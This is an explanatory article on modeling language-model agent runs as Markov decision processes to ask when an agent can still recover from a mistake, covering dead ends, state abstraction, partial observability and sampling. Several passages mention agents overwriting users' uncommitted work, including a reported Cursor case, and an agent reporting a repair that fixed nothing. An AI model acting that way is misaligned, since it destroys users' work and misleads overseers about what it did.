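# Obstacles to modeling language-model agent runs as Markov decision processes when asking what an agent can recover from

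## What does recoverability mean in a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It has states, actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. MDPs are a standard tool in robotics, economics, automated planning and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software.

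A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, by running commands, editing files or operating web pages. When an agent makes a mistake, whoever runs it wants to know whether the run can still end well. In a Markov decision process (MDP), that question has an exact meaning and, if the model is finite, a computable answer. But agent runs don't come as MDPs, and modeling them that way meets several obstacles. These are easier to see after an example that has none of them.

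### The model, the policy and the goal

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Every state has at least one available action, and for each available action the probabilities of the possible next states sum to 1. A set of goal states represents success.

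A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. If the rule is random, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define the two quantities that the rest of this discussion depends on. The first, written V^π(s) below, is the probability that a given policy π ever reaches the goal from state s. The second, written V*(s), is the highest such probability that any policy attains. Le Roux and Pérez (2017) point out in *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* that some policy with one fixed action per state attains this maximum, so remembering earlier steps or choosing actions at random cannot raise it.

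### The agent as a loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. The program combines its instructions and the user's request into a text and sends it to the language model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the text, and sends the longer text to the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message.

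An agent run seems to translate naturally into an MDP. The action is the tool call, the transition is what the call does to the machine, and the policy is the language model together with the program around it. The state is harder to define because much of the machine is hidden from the agent, but we can take it as given for now. In Bolin's description, the final message ends the loop whether or not the work is any good. An agent can report a repair that fixed nothing, so stopping doesn't show that it reached the goal, and the goal needs a separate test.

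### A coding agent with five ways to go

For example, an agent might have to fix a bug in a project where the user has uncommitted work (changes not yet saved in the version history). The task counts as solved if the bug is gone and the user's work is still there. This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| State | Action | Chance that this agent picks it | Where it leads |
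|---|---|---|---|
| Start | investigate | 1 | R, the right diagnosis (0.6); W, a wrong one (0.4) |
| R | edit carefully | 0.9 | Solved |
| R | edit in bulk | 0.1 | L, an uncommitted file overwritten |
| W | re-read the evidence | 0.2 | R |
| W | patch on | 0.8 | Failed (0.875); L (0.125) |
| L | anything | 1 | Failed |

In state L the agent is still running, and it may go on to fix the bug and pass all the tests, but there is no other copy of the file it overwrote. A user of the code editor Cursor reported a real case of this kind in a forum post, *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*. The agent ran a command that reset a bibliography file to its last committed version, which erased several new entries. Neither the version history nor the editor's history had a copy of them.

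This agent's chances follow by working from the end of the run toward the beginning:

- V^π(L) = 0.
- V^π(R) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- V^π(W) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.18, because patching on leads only to Failed or to L.
- V^π(Start) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.54 + 0.072 = 0.612.

To compute V*, we take the best action in each state and ignore what this agent tends to do. Careful editing always solves the task from R, so V*(R) = 1. Re-reading the evidence leads from W to R, so V*(W) = 1 as well, and therefore V*(Start) = 1. Only V*(L) is 0.

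### Three questions that sound alike

"Can the agent still recover?" can mean at least three things.

- Can some policy reach the goal from here with positive probability?
- How high is V*(s), the best achievable success probability?
- How high is V^π(s), the success probability of this particular agent?

At W the answers are yes, 1 and 0.18. Someone who watched a hundred runs pass through W would see about 82 fail and might well conclude that W is unrecoverable. That conclusion would be wrong, although it would be fair to say that this agent usually fails from W.

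The gap between the two values also shows where a repair would help most. If the agent learned to re-read the evidence every time it reached W and changed nothing else, its success rate from Start would rise from 0.612 to 0.9. If it instead gave up bulk edits but kept its habits in W, the rate would rise only to 0.68. Most of the failures come from runs that were still fully recoverable when the agent settled for a bad patch.

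Since no policy beats the best one, V^π(s) never exceeds V*(s). A single success from a state therefore proves that the state was recoverable, but repeated failures prove very little about V*, because a different policy might have done better. This limits what researchers can learn by repeatedly restarting an agent from the same moment.

### Dead ends, rescue states and safe states

Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state with V*(s) = 0. For a long time, planning theory mostly assumed that there were no such states. The classic problem class, the stochastic shortest path problem, requires a policy that reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and its basic algorithms fail to converge when no such policy exists. A narrower notion is also useful for agent runs. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes a dead end for one policy, from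 which that policy never reaches the goal, from a dead end for every policy. An agent that always keeps patching would make W a dead end for its own policy, but not for every policy.

The opposite notion comes from medicine. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, studied patients with sepsis in intensive care. They define a dead-end state as one from which a bad outcome follows with probability 1 whatever the later treatments. A rescue state is one from which a good outcome is reachable with probability 1. Both terms apply only before the end, so death and recovery themselves are neither. The definitions lead to a pair of tests that look one step ahead:

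- A state is a dead end exactly when every action leads, with probability 1, to another dead end or to the bad outcome.
- A state is a rescue state exactly when at least one action leads, with probability 1, to another rescue state or to the good outcome.

In the coding example, L is a dead end, and Start, R and W are all rescue states. Being in a rescue state doesn't guarantee recovery, because the agent must still take the right action at every later step. From W, this agent does so in fewer than one run in five.

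Many states are neither dead ends nor rescue states. If we change the example so that the agent in L can make one attempt to restore the file from a backup, which works 30% of the time and then leads to R, then V*(L) = 0.3. L is no longer a dead end, but it is not a rescue state either.

Fatemi and colleagues also derive a rule from the definitions that an agent should choose an action with a probability no higher than the best chance of a good outcome that remains after it. In W, the best chance after continuing to patch is 0, so the rule forbids it, but the agent in the example does it 80% of the time. The rule is much harder to apply to real patients, because whether a state is a dead end depends on all possible treatments, and hospital records contain only the ones doctors chose. The team had to estimate the values with neural networks and set thresholds for calling a state a dead end.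 They estimated that 12% of the treatments that terminally ill patients received reduced their chances of survival, but the accuracy of this figure depends on how well the model fits.

Research on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to avoid damage while they learn, classifies states differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts all states into failure states, where a run has ended because of a danger; dead-end states, from which every policy ends in failure; and safe states, which are all the others. The paper's example is a car heading for an obstacle. Once the car is too close to stop at its current speed, it is in a dead-end state, even though it has not crashed yet.

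"Safe" is a weak condition here. The version of L with the unreliable backup counts as safe because it has a 30% chance of recovery. Failure in this work also means damage, so a car that never leaves the garage is safe even though it gets nowhere. To use the partition for agent tasks, one has to count an unsolved task as a failure.

More usefully, the paper criticizes earlier methods for judging a state's safety by how well the policy under training coped with it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. They instead train a separate recovery policy whose only aim is safety, and judge states by how well that policy copes. We would make the same error in the coding example if we called every state with V^π below 0.5 lost, because that would group W, where the agent needs a better next step, with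 L, where recovery is impossible.

### Finding dead ends by searching backward

In a finite MDP nobody has to try out policies to find the dead ends. A search that starts at the goal and runs backward is enough:

1. Put all goal states into a set and give them distance 0.
2. Add every state that has at least one action with a positive probability of leading into the set. Its distance is one more than that of the nearest state it can reach.
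3. Repeat until a round adds nothing.

The states that are never added have infinite distance, and Chatterjee and colleagues prove that these are exactly the states with V*(s) = 0. In the coding example, Solved has distance 0. The first round adds R, through careful editing. The second adds W, through re-reading, and Start, through investigating. The third adds nothing, so Failed, where the run is already over, and L, the one dead end, have infinite distance.

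Le Roux and Pérez show that whether a state is a dead end depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, and that a computer can determine this in time polynomial in the size of the model. If investigating led to the right diagnosis once in a million runs instead of six times in ten, the list of dead ends would be the same, so nobody has to estimate the probabilities to find it. But the yes-or-no answer shouldn't be given too much weight, because a state with V* of one in a million passes the test just as W does.

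Running the same search on one particular agent's Markov chain finds the dead ends for that agent. *A Comparison of Sequential and GPU Implementations of Iterative Methods* (2012) gives the usual method, which sorts the chain's states by whether they reach the goal with probability 0, probability 1, or a probability in between. For the coding agent, Start, R and W all fall in between, although V* is 1 for each of them.

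To get V* itself one does need the probabilities. The value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average over the states it may lead to:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V*(s′), with V* = 1 at the goal.

This equation can have incorrect solutions. If L has an extra action, "wait", that leads back to L, the equation holds at L for any value between 0 and 1, because waiting makes the value of L equal to itself. Chatterjee and colleagues call such solutions spurious. One way to exclude them is to run the backward search first and set the value of every dead end to 0.

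One path, re-reading and then editing carefully, is enough to show that W is recoverable, but showing that L is a dead end requires ruling out every action in L and in every state that can follow it. In the table, that claim rests entirely on the word "anything". The Cursor user had looked in two places for the lost entries, and if there had been a forgotten backup on another disk, the run would have been in a different state.

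### Going back is a different matter

Some recent work uses "recovery" to mean returning to an earlier state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which concerns agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, treats a state as irreversible if no sequence of actions leads back to where runs begin. An irreversible state need not be a dead end. For example, an agent whose task is to send an email cannot unsend it, but it has completed the task. In the coding example, a run gets from W to the goal through R without returning to Start. If the goal is reachable from wherever runs begin, though, every dead end is irreversible, because a run that could get back there could still reach the goal.

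Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, also use recovery to mean a return to an earlier situation, and their experiments with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard provide some evidence of the gap between V^π and V*. They took successful runs, pushed the agent off track at an intermediate step, and checked whether it could restore the earlier situation well enough for the remaining actions of the original run to succeed. Agents that carried on as usual rarely managed it. A dedicated recovery policy, which received the earlier situation as its target, raised the success rate by more than a factor of ten. A different policy could therefore recover from error states that the agents' ordinary behavior seldom led out of.

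### What the calculation took for granted

Every figure above came from a table that somebody wrote in advance. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Centric Decision Process* that web browsers, code terminals and similar environments supply no such table. These environments output text without specifying what the states are, which transitions took place or when the task is done. The coding example relied on four things.

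- **Fixed states.** Any two runs in W count as being in the same place, whatever the wrong diagnosis was and whatever the agent has read or changed on the way.
- **A fixed action set.** W offers two actions. A real agent can type any command it likes, and "anything" in the row for L then covers a great deal.
- **Stable transition probabilities.** Patching on fails outright with probability 0.875 on every visit. V^π needs the agent's habits to hold still too, so that it re-reads the evidence 20% of the time regardless of what its context contains.
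- **A goal test.** Something has to tell Solved from Failed. Bang and colleagues mention an agent that tidies a folder as asked and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A test that looked only at the bug would count a similar run through L as a success, and L would no longer be a dead end.

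## What counts as the state of an agent run?

Two real runs in W, the state with the wrong diagnosis, can differ in the files they have changed, the text the model has read and the number of steps that remain. Under the Markov assumption, we can treat them as being in the same state only if none of these differences changes the probabilities of what happens after a given action.

### What can change the rest of a run

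For an agent that works on a computer, a model that omits any of the following can fail this test:

- the files and running processes on the machine
- the context, which is the text the language model reads before it acts
- stored memory, meaning notes that the agent saves outside its context and can load later
- outside services, such as a remote code repository, a mailbox or a shop's order system
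- the clock, because passwords and approvals expire
- the remaining budget of steps, tokens or money

Under a step limit, the state has to include the number of steps left. From W, the agent needs two steps to solve the task, one to re-read the evidence and one to edit carefully. W is therefore a rescue state when two steps are left but a dead end when only one is, although nothing on the machine is different.

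V^π depends directly on the context, because the model chooses its actions after reading it. V* is the success probability under the best possible policy, which a misleading sentence in the context wouldn't affect. But V* can still depend on the context if the context holds the only copy of something the task needs, such as an access key that a website displayed once.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) divides the state of a run into six parts so that a system can decide where an interrupted agent should resume. The parts are the operational state, the versions of the files or other artifacts the agent is working on, the claims it keeps in memory, the execution history, the stored checkpoints, and the records of which checks each version passed. Outside services and the clock are not separate parts, though the definition allows extra components.

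The parts of the state can disagree, which matters more than the exact list of parts. A note in memory may describe an older version of a file. A checkpoint may contain work that failed its check. The history may record a call to an outside service without showing whether the call took effect, so two runs with identical records can be in different situations. For example, if a request to place an order times out, the order may or may not exist, and retrying may place it twice.

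We therefore can't treat the most convenient part as the whole state. Suppose the coding agent has overwritten the user's file, but its notes still describe the file as untouched. The run is in L because of what is on the disk, regardless of the notes. But we also need the notes to predict what the agent will do next, since an agent that believes the file is safe has no reason to look for a backup.

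### The last output, the machine or the whole history

The last observation is the easiest candidate to record, but it is too coarse. "All tests passed" can appear after an edit that solved the task, but it can also appear in L, after the agent has destroyed the user's work and can no longer succeed.

A full snapshot of the machine distinguishes them. Many agents work in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the program that runs the virtual machine can save all of its memory and disk. The snapshot includes the context only if the agent program also runs in the virtual machine, and it never includes outside services. For example, restoring the snapshot doesn't undo a faulty change that the agent has pushed to a remote repository.

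Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, propose a smaller state for debugging, made up of the current codebase and the relevant execution or compiler logs. This may be enough to predict whether the agent can fix the bug, but it isn't enough to test the whole goal of the coding example, because the codebase in L looks the same as one in which nobody had written the lost lines. Testing the whole goal also requires a copy of the user's work from the start of the run.

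The third candidate is the whole history, meaning the task and every action and observation since. It satisfies the Markov assumption by construction, because each step only adds an action and its result, and the current state already includes everything earlier that could help predict the next one. When the history doesn't show some fact, such as whether a backup exists, the transition probabilities average over the possibilities.

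The price is the number of states. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, examine the version of this idea that developers use when they train language models to reason. A state is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. An action is the next token, and the transition appends it. If the vocabulary V has |V| tokens and sequences may have up to H of them, the state space is the union of V^k for k from 0 to H. Its size is

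|V|⁰ + |V|¹ + … + |V|^H = (|V|^(H+1) − 1) / (|V| − 1).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens, that comes to about 10^500,000 states. Even ten tokens allow about 10^50.

Samineni and colleagues object that such a model is an MDP only in a degenerate sense. Appending a token has a deterministic result and the reward comes at the end, so the steps collapse into a single choice of a complete answer. This objection is weaker for agents with tools, because a command's output comes from outside the language model, which can't always predict it. But for these agents too, every state contains the path that led to it.

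If states are histories, the graph of states is a tree, because histories only grow, and a run visits each node at most once. Two runs share a node only if they have been identical up to that point. In the coding example, R would split into two states, one for runs that diagnosed the bug correctly at once and another for runs that came through W. The earlier calculation of V^π(W) used 0.9 for both, which would not be justified here without measuring the second state separately.

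When the state is the full history, each history still has a V^π and a V*, and a history with V* = 0 is still a dead end. But a log of ordinary runs usually contains a long history only once, and a single success or failure is very little evidence about the probability of success.

Yuan and Xie show how much a learner benefits when states repeat. In their simplest experiment, an agent has to learn a combination of ten correct actions, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. A small neural network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. A network given the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps. Actions taken before a reset are irrelevant after it, but the second network had to learn this separately for each list.

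They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on logic puzzles, once with the history of moves and once with explicit states. On Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, accuracy was 2.5% with the history and 76.1% with explicit states. On Sudoku the gap was small, 92.3% against 97.1%. Sokoban is a good small example of recoverability, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, whatever moves put it there. But in these puzzles the board is the complete state. Agent runs have no such board, so the results show how much a good state would help but not how to construct one.

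### Merging histories into states

A state abstraction is a function φ that gives each detailed situation a label, and situations with the same label count as one state. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning model that writes either "Therefore x = 5" or "Thus we conclude x equals 5". The tokens differ, but a sensible φ gives both the same label.

To keep the Markov assumption, the abstraction must be lumpable, a condition that Emadi traces to Kemeny and Snell (1960). If two situations h and h′ have the same label, they must have the same probability of moving to each label z:

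P(next label = z | h) = P(next label = z | h′), for every z.

For V^π, these probabilities depend partly on which actions the agent tends to choose. For V*, the condition has to hold for each action separately. In both cases, no label may cover both situations that meet the goal and situations that don't.

Suppose the log in the coding example doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right, so someone merges R and W into a single label, "diagnosis made". The condition then fails. Over many runs, about 56.7% of the steps from this label lead to Solved and 7.4% lead back to the label. The rest lead to Failed or L. These rates give a success probability from the label of 0.567 / (1 − 0.074), or about 0.612.

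This value exactly matches the agent's overall success rate, which makes the merged model look accurate, but it is wrong in both R, where the true value is 0.9, and W, where it is 0.18. It also depends on how often runs enter each state. If the agent made the right diagnosis 90% of the time instead of 60%, the label's value would rise to 0.828, even though R and W would be unchanged.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a deterministic example of the same problem. Actions a and b lead from one state to two different states, which the abstraction merges. From the merged state, action a leads to state 3 if the previous action was a, and to state 4 if it was b, but the merged state's label does not record the previous action. One can still define an MDP over the labels by averaging over the merged states, but the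 weights are a free choice, and different weights produce different MDPs.

One can always split labels until lumpability holds, which is why Emadi regards it as a modeling choice. But the splitting may have to continue until each label is a full history, so this guarantee is of little use unless a much coarser labeling also works.

Approximate lumpability is a more realistic aim. Emadi proves that if merging states introduces an error of at most δ at each step, it can add up to 2(H − t)δ to the error in the predicted distribution of outcomes, where H − t is the number of steps left. The error here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With 50 steps left and δ = 0.001, the added error is at most 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so it rules nothing out. For agent runs with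 hundreds of steps, a useful bound would require a δ so small that it would be hard even to measure.

To answer the yes-or-no question of whether a situation is a dead end, a labeling only has to keep dead ends separate from recoverable situations. If L and W shared a label, the search backward from the goal would reach that label through W, and the lost file would disappear from the list of dead ends. The coarsest labeling that avoids this has two labels for unfinished runs, "dead end" and "recoverable", but assigning them requires already knowing which situations are dead ends.

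### Is there a state space to find?

Jeong and colleagues doubt that more data or better labels can solve the problem. They say that MDP analysis requires the states, the checked transitions, a criterion for when the task is done, and a mapping from observations to states, and that no language environment provides this mapping.

The argument is that whether two situations can share a label depends on what the agent is trying to do. On a shopping site, an agent summarizing a page can ignore differences that matter to an agent checking out. An abstraction that suits every possible goal must keep nearly all of the history, and any coarser one suits only some goals. The goal isn't part of the environment, so the environment alone can't determine the right state space, and without a fixed state space there are no transition probabilities to estimate. On this view, the problem is that the state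 space is unspecified, which more data wouldn't fix.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to recoverability, because asking whether a run can still succeed already presupposes a goal. We need an abstraction only for the task at hand, not one that covers both summarizing and shopping, and Jeong and colleagues accept that a family of abstractions, one per goal, could exist. Someone still has to state the goal completely, including conditions such as preserving the user's uncommitted work. Users rarely spell these out, so two careful people could build different state spaces for the same run.

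An agent's virtual machine has a definite state, namely the contents of its memory, processor and disk, so the claim that there is no underlying state also goes too far here. That state and incoming data together determine what the machine does next. But there are too many possible states to list. Even a small machine, with one gigabyte of storage in total, has 8 billion bits and so 2^8,000,000,000 possible configurations, almost none of which will ever occur twice.

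The other difficulty is access to the state. A researcher can read the whole disk of a virtual machine, while the agent sees only what its commands print. The database behind a live website also has a definite state, but only the site's operator can inspect it. For such a site, Jeong and colleagues are right for practical purposes, because neither the agent nor the researcher can tell whether two visits began from the same state. Their remedy, the State-Centric Decision Process, builds states from checked statements. It also has to assume that the environment's response depends on the past only through the latest checked statement and the remaining plan.

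### When the agent can't see the state

The standard model for limited access is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, define it by finite sets of states, actions and signals, a starting distribution over states, and a function that gives the probability of each next state and signal after each action. The agent receives the signal but never the state. It can use Bayes' rule to compute a belief from the signals, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. Its policy may depend on all its past actions and signals.

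This fits an agent that reads command output. It also separates what is possible from what the agent can bring about with the information it has. Suppose that two backups of the lost file exist, only one is current, and restoring either one deletes the other. If nothing shows which is which, an agent can restore the current one with probability at most 0.5. But V* calculated from the true state is 1, because in either case some action works. A researcher who computes V* from snapshots of the machine may therefore call a run fully recoverable when no agent in that position could count on recovering the file.

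Hidden states don't change which states are dead ends in the strict sense, however. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the goal is reachable with positive probability exactly when the graph of possible transitions contains a path to it. An agent that picks every action uniformly at random has some chance of following such a path, even if it observes nothing, and no policy can reach the goal without one. The backward search from the coding example therefore works unchanged. The probability may be tiny, though. If there are 100 actions to choose from at each step, the random agent has a 10^−20 chance of completing a particular ten-action path, even if every action works as intended.

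Questions about higher probabilities become much harder:

| Question about the goal | Agent sees the state | State hidden from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable with positive probability? | Graph search | The same graph search |
| Reachable with probability 1? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachable with probability as close to 1 as we like? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| What is the highest probability, even approximately? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

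An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved by an algorithm, but the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model, and no polynomial-time algorithm is possible. The problem is this hard partly because a policy may need to remember so much. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger show that a policy that reaches the goal with certainty can need a number of memory states exponential in the size of the model. If the policy may use only the current observation, the problem becomes NP-complete, according to *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015). A negative answer then rules out only policies that use just the current observation, and a policy with memory might still reach the goal.

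Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every model. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, and that approximate versions of this question are undecidable too. The proof adapts an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a threshold. For an agent that receives no useful signals, a plan is such a string, with actions in place of symbols. Plans can be arbitrarily long, and there is no general rule for when to stop searching for a better one.

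Real agent runs have budgets, so the result doesn't rule out computing V* for them. With a fixed step limit and finite sets of actions and signals, there are finitely many plans, and a computer could in principle check them all. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that every known method can take exponential time. Limiting the search to policies with a short description lowers the theoretical complexity, as *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports, but even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is still hard.

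Better signals also help. Asadi and colleagues study POMDPs in which each visit to a state has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the state exactly. For this class, every question in the table has an exponential-time algorithm. Ordinary agent environments don't meet this condition, because a command's output never includes the whole state of the machine. A status report covering everything relevant to the task would come closer.

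None of this answers Jeong and colleagues' objection to POMDPs that updating a belief already requires the list of states and their transition probabilities. A POMDP allows for an agent that can't see the state, but the person who builds the model still has to define those states and probabilities.

### What the agent's memory allows

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases by the kind of memory that the program around the language model carries from one step to the next. It treats the language model as choosing randomly among the actions that the program permits.

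If an agent's memory has a fixed limit, the agent and its environment form a finite Markov chain or MDP after suitable abstraction. One example is a flight-booking agent that stores only a destination, a date and a budget, each from a finite list. Standard software can then compute, for instance, the probability that the agent books a flight without the user's confirmation.

If the memory can grow but works as a stack, where the agent can remove only the most recent entry, the run can be modeled as a pushdown system. A manager agent that delegates a subtask, waits for the result and then resumes its own work fits this pattern. Such a system can have infinitely many configurations, but there are methods for analyzing reachability in it.

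If the agent can write unlimited notes or files and reread any of them, it can simulate a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can then decide in general whether the agent will ever reach a given situation, even if the analyst can see everything.

The same kind of agent can fall into different cases depending on its memory. A loop that alternates between reasoning and tool calls may count as finite if it can re-read only a fixed window of its history, but it belongs to the third case if it has a file store with no size limit. Coding agents write files and read them again, so they resemble the third case, but disk quotas and step limits make any actual run finite. These limits restore decidability in principle, but a bounded context window is enough to produce the 10^500,000 sequences counted above, which are too many to enumerate.

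Koohestani and colleagues also use "MDP" differently from the coding example. In that example, the agent made the open choices, and V* came from making them as well as possible. Their models already include the agent's random policy, and the open choices represent tool behavior that nobody has assigned probabilities to. The highest probability of success in such a model is what this agent would achieve if its tools behaved as favorably as possible. This is a best case for V^π and can be far below V*.

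The finite case also depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy. First, all information that affects the agent's decisions has to pass through the declared memory, but anything left in the context can also influence the next choice. Second, the set of actions has to be finite. Koohestani and colleagues make it finite either by sorting the text that tools accept into finitely many classes, for example by treating all invalid inputs as one symbol, or by relying on the limited length of a model's output.

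## What happens to the definitions when an action can be any text?

A real coding agent in W isn't limited to the two actions in the table, because it can type any command that fits within the model's output limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,000 possible texts of 200 tokens. The output limit keeps the set of actions finite, so the definitions of V* and of a dead end still apply. But they are no longer very informative, because some policy can reach the goal from almost every state.

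### One command can contain the whole solution

W always passes this test, because one command can contain the complete, correct patch, and the agent doesn't need to re-read the evidence first. With one step left, W was a dead end when the only way out led through R, but now one step is enough. The same is true of almost any task whose result is text, because some command replaces whatever the agent has misunderstood or written badly with correct work.

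The remaining losses are ones that typing can't undo. Some are external, such as a missed deadline or a confidential file sent to the wrong person. L is a loss of information, because no copy of the overwritten file exists.

Strictly speaking, even L passes the test. The lost lines are a finite text, so some command writes them back character for character. The agent doesn't know which command that is, but if it types at random, it has some chance of producing it. If the file lost 500 tokens, that chance is about 10^−2,500 per attempt. So we can call L a dead end only if we treat such a small chance as zero. The chance also depends on what the file contained. An agent could perhaps look up the bibliography entries that the Cursor user lost, but not an unpublished paragraph.

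### Every text has some probability

Asking about one particular agent doesn't solve the problem. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so every finite text has a positive probability in every context, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) derives a lower bound of 1 / (T · exp(2B/τ)) on each token's probability, where T is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, B bounds the size of the model's output weights, and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random as it rises. An agent that samples from these probabilities without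 altering them therefore has V^π > 0 in W, and even in L.

Recovery depends on the total probability of all the texts that do the job, so an agent can be good at a task even if each of those texts is very unlikely. Suppose a fix is 200 tokens long and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9. The probability of exactly this text is 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. But many other texts may do the same job, with different variable names or a different order of lines. If 0.0995 of the remaining 0.1 at each token goes to alternatives that work equally well, the agent produces a working fix with probability 0.9995^200, or about 90%. If none of the alternatives work, the probability of a working fix is still 7 in 10 billion.

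Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, take a similar step for conversations. The probability of any one sentence approaches zero as its length grows, so they define a meaning as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, and ask whether a model can reach any sentence in the class. They also define a θ-reachable set of sentences with a probability of at least θ. Two commands can be tested for equivalence more directly, by running both from the same state and comparing the results, but the answer may hold only for that state. For example, deleting a folder by its short name has the same effect as deleting it by its full path only if the agent is in the right directory.

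### Sampling settings change what is reachable

Many systems set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p.

This can turn W into a dead end for the agent. Suppose its chance of re-reading the evidence is 4% instead of 20%, every command for re-reading starts with the same token, and the remaining 96% goes to a single token that starts a patch. Without truncation, V^π(W) = 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. With p = 0.95, top-p sampling keeps only the token that starts a patch, so V^π(W) = 0. With p = 0.97, it keeps both tokens and W is recoverable again, although the task, the machine and the model's weights are the same.

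Welleck and colleagues prove that truncation can even prevent a model from ever stopping. They construct a model that always ranks the end-of-text token last. It stops with probability 1 when sampled from its full distribution, but dropping even the single least probable token at each step removes the end-of-text token, so an agent with this defect would never finish typing its first command.

DeepSeek (2025) trained its V3.2 model with a method that compares the probabilities of recorded tokens under an older and a newer version of the model. Top-p or top-k sampling truncates the two versions' action spaces differently, which makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore recorded which tokens the older version excluded and excluded the same ones from the newer version.

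*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) analyzes greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token. Each prompt then has exactly one output, so reachability again has a yes-or-no answer, but only for greedy decoding.

### Token, tool call or turn

The number of actions between W and the goal also depends on what counts as one action.

| Unit of action | Possible actions | What one step does |
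|---|---|---|
| Token | One vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 | Adds a token to the text; the machine changes only when a call is complete |
| Tool call | Every text the tools accept | Runs the call and returns its result |
| Whole turn | Every text the model can output | Adds reasoning to the context and runs any call the turn contains |

Treating each token as an action keeps the action set small and fixed. But *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that this makes the steps uneven in a run with many turns. Within a response, each step adds one token, while between responses the environment adds a whole block of text, which makes the values of states harder to learn. Treating tokens as actions also makes mistakes harder to locate. A partly written tool call hasn't destroyed anything, and the model can usually still complete it in a harmless or invalid way. A run therefore typically enters a dead end at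 the token that completes a call, even if the bad decision came much earlier.

*CAPO* (2026) uses complete actions instead. The environment advances once per action, and the probability of an action is the product of its token probabilities. *Stratagem* (2026) counts the whole response as the action, including the reasoning that precedes the executable part, and *Agent-R1* (2025) similarly uses a round of interaction as its unit. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a task with many turns is a standard MDP when whole responses are the actions. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) keeps track of both turns and tokens. It lets the environment's response depend on the whole history, so it also has the problem that histories almost never repeat.

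The choice of unit affects any rule about single actions, even though the model samples the same tokens either way and the agent's chance of success therefore stays the same. For example, Fatemi and colleagues' rule limits an action's probability to the best chance of success that remains after it. If an action is an exact text with a probability of 7 in 10 billion, the agent satisfies this rule almost everywhere. But if the remaining chance is exactly zero, an agent that samples without truncation always violates it.

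The tool call seems the best unit of action for V*, because it is the smallest step that can destroy something outside the context. V^π also requires the reasoning text if the program keeps it in the context, because that text is then part of the model's input for later actions.

### Actions that appear during the run

An agent can install a program, write a script or obtain a permission, and then do things it couldn't do before. MDPs can represent this because the available actions can depend on the state. The state then has to include the installed programs, scripts and permissions.

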